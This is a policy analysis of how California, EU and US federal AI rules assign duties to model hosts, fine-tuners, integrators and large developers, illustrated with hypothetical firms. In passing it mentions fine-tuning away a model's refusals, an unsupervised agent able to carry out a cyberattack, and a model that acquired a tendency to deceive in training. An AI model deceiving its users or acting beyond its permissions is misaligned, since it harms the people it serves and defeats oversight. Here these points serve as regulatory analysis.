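| Cloud firm | Who is paying, how many chips they rent and for how long | A customer's use of its machines |

The operator of a model repository can't see what people do with a model after they download it. A cloud firm knows who its customers are but often doesn't know what they are running, since contracts and encryption can prevent it from seeing their data. Only the inference host can notice somebody using the model to plan an attack on a water company.

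### Firm B under California law

Firm A and Firm B run identical model weights and sell nearly identical services. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report, a risk framework and incident reports from Firm A but nothing from Firm B, because only Firm A is a frontier developer.

This matters most when one of Firm B's customers uses the model to cause a catastrophe. The evidence is then in Firm B's logs, but the duty to report falls on Firm A, which can't see those logs and may first learn of the attack from the news. Firm B doesn't have to tell Firm A or the state.

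The AGPL's similar gap for unmodified copies does users little harm, and a transparency report from Firm B would likewise add little to Firm A's. But only Firm B can supervise its own service. Firm A's report could even mislead Firm B's customers if it describes filters that run only on Firm A's servers.

SB 53 may treat some hosts differently from others for no good reason. Its definition of "deploy", in the copy on Counsel Stack, covers making "a frontier model" available and doesn't specify whose. A cloud company that has trained a frontier model is already a frontier developer. Read literally, the law could require that company to publish a report when it adds Firm A's model to its catalogue, while Firm B, which hasn't trained a frontier model, could add the same model without publishing one. The cloud company could argue that the model isn't new, since Firm A has already deployed it.

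California could close the gap by binding anyone who makes a frontier model available to the public. But a host often can't tell whether a model is over the threshold, because to calculate the training compute it needs to know how much text the developer used as well as having the weights. The state would probably have to publish a list of covered models. It would also have to exempt hosts from duties that only a developer can meet, such as describing the risk assessments done before release.

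### Whether a host has a role under the EU AI Act

Firm B doesn't fit the AI Act's definition of a provider, since it neither developed the model nor had anyone develop it. Similarly, under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository is the provider.

The Act also places duties on importers, who bring foreign companies' products onto the EU market, and on distributors, who supply them further along the chain. Both definitions refer to AI systems, but Firm B sells access to a bare model. If Firm B added a chat window, it could become the provider of a system, but Firm A would still be responsible for the model.

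Meyers and colleagues conclude that the Act barely accounts for hosting platforms. It seems to be written as if each developer deals directly with each customer, although platforms are central to other EU digital laws. They find problems with treating a platform as a distributor or a provider, and no clear answer on whether it could be a supplier of components for high-risk systems. They also doubt that platforms could meet many of a provider's duties.

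Amazon and Microsoft, which both host models, supported the project behind the paper, so this last conclusion suits the project's backers. But it is right about Firm B, which has no records of the training data or the energy used. Meyers and colleagues still want every company in the chain, including hosts, to share information after release, and they think platforms could pass on news of serious incidents, vulnerabilities and updates.

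They also suggest that a host's role should depend partly on how much it supervises or selects its models, and that it would be strange to regulate a pure repository like a commercial platform. The distinction is sensible, but it could discourage moderation, because a repository that started removing dangerous models might acquire duties it could have avoided by ignoring those models.

The EU's approach works only if a model has a provider to hold responsible. There might be no provider if Firm A clearly forbids any use of its model in the Union and Firm B sells access there anyway. The guidelines would make Firm B the provider if it had built the model into a system, but here it only sells access. The model might also have no provider if a thief uploaded Firm A's unreleased weights to a repository, since the thief didn't develop the model and Firm A didn't place it on the market. A court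 might find a way to hold someone responsible, but the guidelines don't supply one.

### California's rule for download sites

One Californian law, AB 853, does bind repositories directly. It amends the state's AI Transparency Act and became law on 13 October 2025, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). From 1 January 2027, a "GenAI hosting platform" must not knowingly make available a generative AI system that doesn't add the required hidden labels to the images, video and audio it generates. The labels identify the system and when it made the content. The rule is meant to expose deepfakes, so it doesn't address text models that can help with hacking.

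The definition of a hosting platform is ungrammatical, but Mayer Brown (2025) reads it as any website or application that lets Californians download a system's source code or weights. Under that reading, it covers Hugging Face but not Firm B, which offers no downloads. California has therefore recreated the ASP loophole for hosts, since the duty applies when they distribute copies of a model but not when they run it for others.

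Firm B could also escape the Act's labelling duty, which falls on whoever "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system. If Firm A added labels using separate software on its own servers, Firm B could run the weights alone and sell unlabelled images without modifying anything. Firm A might have broken the law by publishing weights that produce unlabelled images, but Firm B probably wouldn't have.

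The host rule will apply to far more models than the legislature first planned. The Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold with immediate effect on 30 September 2026, according to the bill's text and history on CalMatters (2026). In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) listed no opposition to the bill, but it recorded a complaint from TechNet, a technology trade association, that the bill made developers police the companies downstream of them. TechNet wanted those companies to be required to comply directly, which is close to an argument for host duties.

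The definition sets no minimum size for hosts either. In August, the software engineering blog The Build pointed out that it covers a small project's release page or a university's mirror as well as Hugging Face and GitHub. The blog predicted that platforms would respond by filtering uploads, blocking Californians or making uploaders vouch for their models, rather than by assessing each model carefully.

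A repository would find it difficult to assess models carefully in any case. SB 1000 requires labels that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as this is technically feasible. As The Build notes, anyone with the weights can remove the labelling in an afternoon. The law therefore either excuses most open-weight image models through the feasibility exception or bans them, and a repository can't tell which from the text.

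The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For developers, large online platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a month-long breach costs a developer about $150,000. The daily rule does not cover hosting platforms, so a repository might owe only $5,000 for the same month, unless a court counted each model or download separately. A $5,000 penalty is trivial for a large company but could close a volunteer's site.

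The word "knowingly" protects hosts, but it also gives them a reason not to test models. A repository that tests its models will learn which ones lack labels and must then remove them, so it has a better defence if it never tests.

Large repositories seem to have worried more about SB 1000's provisions on revoking licences than about its duty on hosts. In June, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the model developer Black Forest Labs in objecting that these provisions conflicted with open source licences, which are meant to be irrevocable. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied that GitHub had misunderstood free software licences and that the models in question weren't free software anyway. The final law keeps the duty on hosts but lets a developer notify a licensee who has broken the rules instead of ending the licence.

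### Identifying the customers of cloud firms

In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of foreign customers. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, compared this to the know-your-customer checks that other industries already make. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to make the same checks, since a customer could otherwise conceal its identity by buying through a reseller.

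Cloud firms would also have had to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. This duty, like AB 853's, depended on the firm's knowledge, but Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included being aware that something was highly probable. A firm that deliberately avoided finding out could still have broken the rule. California could define "knowingly" in the same way.

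The proposal rested on two executive orders, according to Arnold & Porter (2024). President Trump's order of January 2021 called for the identity checks, and President Biden's order of October 2023 added the reports on training. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports. The department had not finalised the rule by March 2025, the date of the copy used for AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024).

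Even a final rule wouldn't have covered American customers, and a foreign group could have avoided it by renting machines through an American company it controlled. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have applied to operators of computing clusters whether or not their customers were foreign.

Cloud firms can also notice training much more easily than misuse. Firm A's training run used 50,000 chips for nearly four months, or about 140 million chip-hours, and no cloud firm could overlook an order that size. Once the weights are public, a criminal could generate a billion tokens with about 2×10^21 operations, which would take 1,400 chip-hours at the training run's efficiency. Running a model is usually less efficient than training it, but even at a tenth of that efficiency the criminal would need only about 20 chips for a month, which would look to the cloud firm like any small company's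 order.

### Whether hosts should have safety duties

The best argument for host duties is that a host may be the only company a regulator can reach. The developer may be abroad, bankrupt or anonymous, while the host has an office, a bank account and paying customers. The argument is strongest for the largest models, whose hardware costs push most users towards a host. Moonshot already relies on users' need for hosts in its licence for Kimi K3, which sets extra terms for larger hosts.

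California accepts similar reasoning in biology. On the day he signed SB 1000, Newsom signed a law requiring gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). These companies may not have designed the sequences they make, but they can still refuse orders. An inference host is in much the same position, since it can check both the customer and the request.

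Screening is harder for a model repository than for a gene synthesis company, which can compare an order with known dangerous sequences. Nobody can tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights, so the repository would have to test each model, and a site with thousands of models could hardly test them all.

A host could more easily check uploads against a list of banned files. Software can compute a short fingerprint from any file, and identical files have identical fingerprints. But changing one weight out of a trillion changes the fingerprint without changing how the model behaves. The check would therefore catch people who upload exact copies, but not anyone trying to avoid it.

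Inference hosts can inspect more, but doing so reduces their customers' privacy. A hospital or law firm may choose a host because it promises not to read or store requests. Automatic filters would let the host check requests without its staff reading them, but the filters would make mistakes, because a security company testing its own network sends much the same requests as an attacker.

Compliance costs could also concentrate the market. Large cloud companies can pay for monitoring, while a small host may have to close or drop its most capable models. Some of the remaining hosts would sell their own models alongside their competitors'. Meyers and colleagues are already concerned that model platforms may favour their own products, and a safety duty would give platforms an acceptable justification for removing rivals' models.

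Duties on hosts also cannot cover private copies. A criminal group with enough money can buy its own machines, and anyone can move to a host in a country without such rules. Fewer people can run a model the size of Kimi K3 on their own machines than can run one that fits on a laptop, but the number will grow as hardware gets cheaper.

These problems count against making every host inspect every model, but narrower duties would avoid most of them. The law could require a repository to remove particular models when a regulator tells it to, and to keep a record of who uploaded any model on the state's list. It could require an inference host serving a listed model to filter for the most dangerous requests, cut off customers who misuse the model, and report serious incidents to both the developer and the regulator. It could require a cloud firm to identify customers who order enough computing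 to train a frontier model. Hosts that offer only small models would have no duties.

Duties on inference hosts would be especially useful because they could still work after a developer publishes the weights. For example, a regulator could require Firm B to add safeguards to a service with thousands of customers.

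## Modifying a model or building it into a product

Firm C trains Firm A's model further and then sells a product built on the result, whereas Firm B only runs the model. Retraining a model and building a product on it are separate acts, and many companies build products without retraining the model. The EU has rules for both, but the American state laws bind the companies that train the largest models and may not cover either.

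### The one-third rule

The AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that it doesn't settle who is then responsible. The European Commission filled this gap in its guidelines. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modifier used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For Firm A's model, that is:

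(2×10^26) ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7×10^25

Firm C used 2×10^25 FLOP, so it doesn't become a provider and has none of the duties for models. If it had used the same amount of compute to train a model from scratch, it would have been at twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold. By starting from Firm A's weights, it probably gets a stronger model and has fewer duties.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because retraining on a given body of text takes more compute for a larger model. By the usual formula, Firm C trained Firm A's trillion-parameter model on about 3.3 trillion tokens. Training a model a tenth of the size on the same text would take a tenth of the compute. The rule therefore treats modifiers of large and small models alike, but it allows the most retraining, in absolute terms, on the models that took the most compute to train.

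Firm C may not know how much compute Firm A used. Firm A must record the figure for regulators, but the European Commission's FAQ doesn't list it among the information that companies building on a model receive. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead use 10^25 for a systemic-risk model and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | One-third threshold | Does a run of 2×10^25 exceed it? |
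|---|---|---|
| Firm A's model, known to have used 2×10^26 | 6.7×10^25 | No |
| A smaller model, known to have used 3×10^25 | 10^25 | Yes |
| A systemic-risk model, compute unknown | 3.3×10^24 | Yes |
| Another general-purpose model, compute unknown | 3.3×10^22 | Yes |

Firm C's status can therefore depend on whether Firm A discloses its training compute. If Firm A keeps it secret, the substitute threshold applies, and Firm C's run is six times that threshold. Firm C might avoid the substitute threshold with a rough estimate, since it only needs to show that the original run used at least 6×10^25 operations. It can count the parameters in the weights it downloaded, so it would only have to show that Firm A trained on at least 10 trillion tokens.

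A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary model must document only its own changes and the data it added. For a systemic-risk model, it must also notify the Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that Firm A should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including Firm C's. Firm A can test some likely modifications before it publishes the weights, but it can't see Firm C's training data or repair Firm C's version.

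The rule has no provision for combining the compute that several modifiers add. If four companies in turn each added 2×10^25 operations to Firm A's model, the total of 8×10^25 would exceed the threshold of a third of the original compute, but no single company would have crossed it. When a customer fine-tunes the model through an API, it is unclear who made the modification, because the customer chooses the training data while Firm A keeps the altered weights. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help decide this, which would often point to Firm A.

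For now, the rule affects very few companies. The Commission describes it as mainly forward-looking and expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, advises other modifiers to record why their changes don't make them providers.

### Whether Firm C is a frontier developer in California

SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run plus any used in later training or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The total for Firm C's version is therefore 2.2×10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model. But Firm C has duties only if it is also a frontier developer, which depends on how much compute it has used or intends to use.

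On a narrow reading of the definition of a frontier developer, only Firm C's own compute counts. Firm C used 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so it is not a frontier developer. On a wide reading, the counting rule for models also applies to developers, so Firm C's total includes the compute Firm A used to train the original weights.

The wide reading would close the loophole for companies that split a large training run between them. But it would also make anyone who materially modified Firm A's model a frontier developer. A student who fine-tuned it over a weekend would owe the same transparency and incident reports as any other small frontier developer. A court would probably choose the narrow reading instead, since the legislature aimed the law at companies that use enormous amounts of compute.

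The narrow reading also has a drawback, because a company could use almost 10^26 operations to retrain Firm A's model, half as many as Firm A used to create it, without acquiring any duties under SB 53. New York's law has the same problem. California could instead set a separate threshold for modifiers, as SB 1047 would have done, but that bill's threshold of 3×10^25 operations still would not have covered Firm C.

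### Small changes with large effects

Suppose Firm C wants only to remove the model's refusals and trains it on 10,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each. By the usual formula, this takes 6×10^19 operations, about a millionth of the amount that would make Firm C a provider. If the training works, the model will help with requests it used to refuse. But a company that used 7×10^25 operations to improve the model's Finnish and Estonian would become a provider, even if the model became no more dangerous.

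The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities. Compute is a worse proxy for the risk a modification adds, because removing a safeguard can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable.

The Commission could try to address this under its existing guidelines. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test covers significant changes in systemic risk. Someone who strips the refusals from Firm A's model arguably meets that test however little compute they use. But the FAQ states that modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed one-third, so a company that relied on the FAQ would have good reason to complain if the Commission fined it for a tiny modification.

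Other changes involve no training. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model from changes to the surrounding system, its safeguards and the people who oversee it. A company can connect a model to external tools, write new standing instructions, loosen a filter or stop requiring a person to approve each action. Suppose Firm C gives the unmodified model a web browser, a command line and permission to work overnight without supervision. The model may then be able to carry out a cyberattack that it could previously only describe. Because this change uses no training compute, it would not trigger any compute threshold.

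### Tests based on capability or risk

A version of SB 1047 took a broader approach. According to a California Assembly summary, it defined a "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing safeguards and combining it with other software. That covers everything Firm C might do, but it would also cover a shop that connected a chatbot to its opening hours. A definition this broad needs a second test to identify the changes that matter.

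Schnurr suggests several such tests for high-risk AI systems. A regulator could ask whether a new function creates or increases a risk, or whether a change significantly affects the system's accuracy, bias or robustness. It could add measurable performance thresholds where possible and publish lists of changes that do and do not count, as European regulators already do for medical software. Draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, contains a similar test of whether an update enables new kinds of attack or makes known ones more likely or more harmful.

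These tests compare the changed product with an earlier risk assessment. To use them for models, a legislature could require Firm A to state which modifications its assessment covered. Firm C would then have to do a new assessment if its changes went beyond those. This would work best for identifiable changes, such as removing refusals or adding a lot of virology data. It would work less well for abilities that emerge unexpectedly during training, since Firm C might have to run expensive tests to learn whether the law applied to it. With a compute threshold, Firm C can find that out before it starts training.

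EU law already has one rule based on what a product can do. Since 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) has banned marketing an AI system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the system has reasonable safeguards against doing so. The ban applies regardless of who trained the underlying model or how much compute was used. A regulator can check an image app by trying to make it produce the banned images, but finding out whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon takes specialists and much more time.

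A rule that combines the two tests seems more practical than either test alone. Duties could apply to the largest modifications, as measured by compute, and to anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a listed model and then distributes it, regardless of compute. The rule would be hard to enforce against anonymous hobbyists, but it would cover a company that openly sold the altered model.

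### When a product is high-risk

A company that builds a model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider of an AI system. Its heaviest duties depend on what the system is for. A system is high-risk if it is intended for certain uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product that EU law requires an independent body to assess, or a safety component of one.

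The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate and robust. Before selling it, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets these requirements.

The high-risk categories only partly match the dangers that frontier laws address. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk because it can treat people unfairly, but a coding agent with a command line and internet access generally isn't high-risk, even if it could break into other companies' computers. The EU relies mainly on the model's provider to deal with that danger.

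Supervision also depends on who made the model. The AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, so it would supervise Firm A's own chatbot. A national authority would normally supervise Firm C's product. If Firm C crossed the one-third threshold and became the provider of its altered model, the AI Office would probably supervise its product instead.

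SB 53 has no separate duties for integrators. A company that hasn't trained a frontier model can build Firm A's model into a product without having to file a report, just as Firm B can host it. Firm A has to consider such products in its own risk work, but the definition of catastrophic risk, in the copy on AGORA, excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm.

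### Article 25: changing someone else's system

Suppose Firm C sells a general office assistant that isn't a high-risk system, and a retailer makes it one by setting it up to rank job applicants. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the retailer becomes the provider of that high-risk system, even if it hasn't changed any code or weights.

Under Article 25, a company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original conformity assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the retailer had bought a recruitment tool, added video analysis and used it to assess existing staff for promotion, that would probably qualify. It is less clear whether changing the scoring through the vendor's settings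 page would. Schnurr notes that a vendor can influence the answer by writing a broad initial assessment, which spares its customers from repeating the work.

Intended purpose is harder to apply to general assistants. If the retailer's recruiters rank applicants themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, it is unclear whether they have given it a high-risk purpose. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn a great many ordinary users into providers. An agent might also start comparing applicants on its own during a broader task, and Article 25 is poorly suited to a purpose that nobody chose. The problem is real, although Schnurr's project received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold.

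Once the retailer becomes the provider, Firm C stops being the provider of that system but must still help the retailer. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires the original provider to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the new provider access for testing. Firm C can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

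However, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's marketing or examples promote them, the law blog datalawgy reports in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. If Firm C's website showed a recruiter ranking candidates, Firm C could itself be the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The requirement is awkward to apply to published weights, because Firm A may not know that a recruitment company has downloaded its model, and it is unclear whether a standard licence would count as the agreement.

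### The postponed deadlines

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, set the final dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, such as recruitment and education
- 2 August 2028 for safety components and regulated products

Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so the retailer doesn't become a provider under it before December 2027. The legislators said they postponed it because delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities would have made compliance more expensive. They also allowed fines for companies that don't help a new provider or don't sign the required agreement with a supplier.

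A system already on the market by the relevant date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. A system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private recruitment tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could remain on sale indefinitely without complying. Its maker would have a reason not to replace its model, even with a safer one, because the replacement might count as a significant change.

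### Bringing an excluded model into Europe

Suppose Firm A offers its model only in the United States and clearly forbids any use in the EU. Firm C builds the unmodified model into a product anyway and sells it in Dublin. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model is then on the EU market, and Firm C is its provider.

Firm C now has the duties for a systemic-risk model that took 2×10^26 operations to train, although it didn't train it. It must notify the Commission, describe the training process and data, evaluate the model and protect it from theft. If it uses Firm A's API, it doesn't have the weights. The rule that limits a modifier's paperwork to its own changes doesn't help Firm C, because it made no changes.

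This is a much heavier burden than Firm C would face for retraining a model that Firm A already sold in Europe. The guidelines understandably aim to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the Union has a provider who complies with the Act. But Firm C could hardly meet these duties without Firm A's cooperation, and Firm A has already refused to let it sell there. In practice, the rule works as a ban on importing the model, and the Commission can enforce it against Firm C.

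It is less clear what Firm A must do to exclude the EU. The exclusion has to be clear and unequivocal and cover products that other companies build on the model. A contract with each API customer could do this. A sentence in the licence is weaker evidence when anyone in Europe can download the weights, especially if Firm A also advertises the model to European companies. If the exclusion failed, Firm A would be the provider.

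### How much to ask of integrators

Product builders know things that a model's developer can't. Firm C knows which tools its product can use, which customers have it and when a person checks its work. It can restrict the product's permissions and test the whole product in the setting where people will use it. Firm A would have to guess these details for thousands of possible products.

Some risks appear only when several products work together. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first vendor updates its system and makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm was calibrated to the old scores, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The hospital is better placed than either vendor to notice this, because it runs both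 systems.

Companies that build a model into a product often can't inspect or fix the model. A company using an API sees only the model's answers, and the developer may update the model without notice. Even a company that holds the weights may lack the staff to find or remove a dangerous ability. If the law made all these companies responsible for the model's safety, most would have to rely on the developer's documents, and the duty would produce paperwork without improving safety.

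Providers and licensees can divide the work by contract, and Orrick outlines ways to do so. But a small company has little power to negotiate with Firm A, which may use its standard terms to pass on responsibilities that only Firm A can carry out. Heavy duties could also push integrators towards the few suppliers with large legal departments.

A legislature could instead make each company responsible for what it controls. The developer would test the model, disclose its known weaknesses and warn customers before changing it. The integrator would limit the product's permissions, keep logs, provide a way to stop it and report serious incidents to both the regulator and the developer. These duties could start only when a product lets a frontier model act on outside systems without human approval, which would exempt a shop whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours. An integrator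 knows when it gives a product that permission and can revoke it without access to the model's weights.

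## Duties that follow the company rather than an act

If a safety duty depends on an act, such as training a model, releasing it or giving it new tools, a company can argue that it hasn't performed that act. A legislature could avoid these arguments by regulating the company itself. Once a company did enough frontier development, it would owe safety duties whatever it was doing with any particular model. American law already regulates many banks and insurers in this way.

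In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose attaching AI safety duties to the company rather than to a particular act. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave open what the duties would be, which could range from simple disclosure to supervision as close as that of nuclear power plants. Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after they wrote the paper.

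### The argument and its weak points

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with the difficulty of choosing which models to regulate. OpenAI launched o1 around the time Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The model improved mainly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold.

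Automated research makes the choice harder. Suppose Firm A's model invents a more efficient design, and Firm A uses it to train a successor with only 5×10^25 operations. A company rule would still cover Firm A, but a compute rule would have to specify whether the successor has the same status as the earlier model.

But spending is also a proxy for danger, and it rises with salaries and chip prices as well as with capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, agrees that laws shouldn't rely on training compute alone. Still, outsiders can check compute against hardware records, while a regulator would have to go through a private company's accounts to verify its research budget.

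Ball and Ramakrishnan are more persuasive when they argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish its own safety controls. It might also combine a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows about them. Rules about each model's properties could miss this. But the argument supports company-wide duties more than a company-based trigger. A law could apply once a company used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and then cover everything the company did. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step.

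Ball and Ramakrishnan are also wary of regulating how people use AI. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. By their reading, a small business might have needed one to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The business also couldn't detect or repair a tendency to deceive that a model had acquired in training. But users and product builders control what a model can access, and its developer often doesn't. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use may be justified.

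Ball and Ramakrishnan's remaining premise is that frontier companies are few and change more slowly than models. They count five to ten in the United States, so a regulator could concentrate its scarce experts on them. KPMG also thinks only a few companies may currently meet the state laws' thresholds, but that the number could rise rapidly by 2030. If dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risks.

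### How far American laws already go

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act use company size to decide how extensive a frontier developer's duties are. Under all of them, a company has these duties only if it has trained a frontier model or started to.

| Law or proposal | Training needed first? | Size test, including affiliates | Main duties the size test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Risk framework and internal-use summaries |
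| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | The same | The same, plus a yearly outside audit |
| FRONTIER, large developer | Yes | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Risk framework, internal-use summaries and a yearly outside audit |
| FRONTIER, very large developer | Yes | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |
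| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | No | More than $1 billion in AI development spending, last year or planned this year; affiliates not mentioned | Left open |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that company-size tests may catch huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI. The training requirement addresses this objection, because a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties until it trains a frontier model. But a company could spend $10 billion on models that each used 9×10^25 operations and never be covered by these laws.

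Even for a large developer, the duties mostly concern its frontier models. The risk frameworks in the Illinois General Assembly's act and in FRONTIER both apply to those models. Firm A's smaller models could fall outside both frameworks, including a group of small agents that are dangerous only together. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover them.

Illinois's audit requirement comes closest to a duty on the company itself. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, even if it hasn't released anything, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish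 a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

The audit checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares this kind of check to glancing at an essay to see whether it answers the question. FRONTIER would require a similar audit for large developers. For very large ones, a verification organisation would also judge whether the framework was good enough and report at least every six months.

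Auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence.

The executive branch is considering another company-based model, a self-regulatory organisation like those in finance. Under a proposal on Lawfare, every frontier developer would have to follow the organisation's rules, which would have the force of law. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The organisation could presumably update its rules faster than Congress could amend a statute, but someone would still have to define "frontier developer".

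### What a continuous duty solves

A company-based duty works well for internal use. An auditor who visits Firm A during its six months of private use can examine how staff use the model, and nobody has to decide whether the model is "on the market".

Attaching duties to the company also makes the boundaries between models less important. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, and suggests that legislators may want to regulate developers or families of models instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models they are training, storing or offering. Firm A couldn't avoid this report by calling a new model an update or a release a preview.

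Regular reports can arrive too late, though. If Firm A reported in January and July, it could train a model, discover a dangerous ability and open its API between the two dates. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest an extra disclosure when a company makes a major decision that is likely to increase capabilities substantially or create a serious risk. This is a sensible addition, but it reintroduces a trigger, and people can argue over which decisions are major. A duty to finish testing before release also has to be tied to a specific act, in this case release.

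### Companies that size tests miss

Legislators disagree about how to measure a company's size. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, favours revenue tests because small teams can build costly models. Representative Scott Franklin, a FRONTIER cosponsor, said in the announcement from Jay Obernolte's office that tying the bill to large research investments would spare smaller innovators. The main question is whether a small team with an expensive and possibly dangerous model should count as small.

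FRONTIER counts a company as large or very large only if it has both high revenue and high spending. King warns that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue and still not count as very large. Such a company wouldn't count as large either, so it wouldn't need a risk framework, an audit or internal-use summaries. King would require a company to meet only one of the two tests. The earlier Great American AI Act went further in sparing small companies, since it put a revenue threshold in the definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

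The tests can also lag behind a company's growth. If a developer made its first sales in January 2027 and earned $3 billion that year, California wouldn't treat it as large until January 2028. FRONTIER would recalculate every month and then allow 90 days to publish a framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording could apply earlier because it includes planned spending.

A test based only on spending would also miss some capable companies. At the price Pistillo and Villalobos give for training, Firm A's run would cost about $200 million. A company that trained one such model and spent less than $800 million on other development would stay below the $1 billion threshold. Firm C's run would cost about $20 million, so Firm C would also be exempt unless it spent a great deal elsewhere.

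Firm B could spend billions on running models and still avoid the duties, because hosting isn't development. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a test based on computing spending, which could cover large hosts if it included the cost of serving customers. That would partly answer Ansari's complaint that existing thresholds attach no duties to running a model. But Firm B's duties would then need to suit a host.

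FRONTIER's spending test can also miss state support. It counts amounts a developer has "paid or incurred", including in foreign commerce, so if a government supplied chips and electricity for free, the test would understate the size of the project. A regulator could count those resources at market prices, but might struggle to get reliable figures from abroad.

### Affiliates and spin-offs

Without a rule on affiliates, Firm A could train its models in a subsidiary with no revenue and sell them through another. Under SB 53, this split would not reduce the revenue counted, because the law adds together the revenue of companies that control one another or have the same controlling owner. The definition of an affiliate on Counsel Stack covers both direct control and control through other companies.

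FRONTIER's definition of "affiliate" seems to contain a drafting mistake. In the July text from the U.S. House, all three ways of being an affiliate involve control "through an intermediary". Under a literal reading, a subsidiary that Firm A owned directly wouldn't count. A court might well reject that result, but Congress could remove the doubt by copying California's wording.

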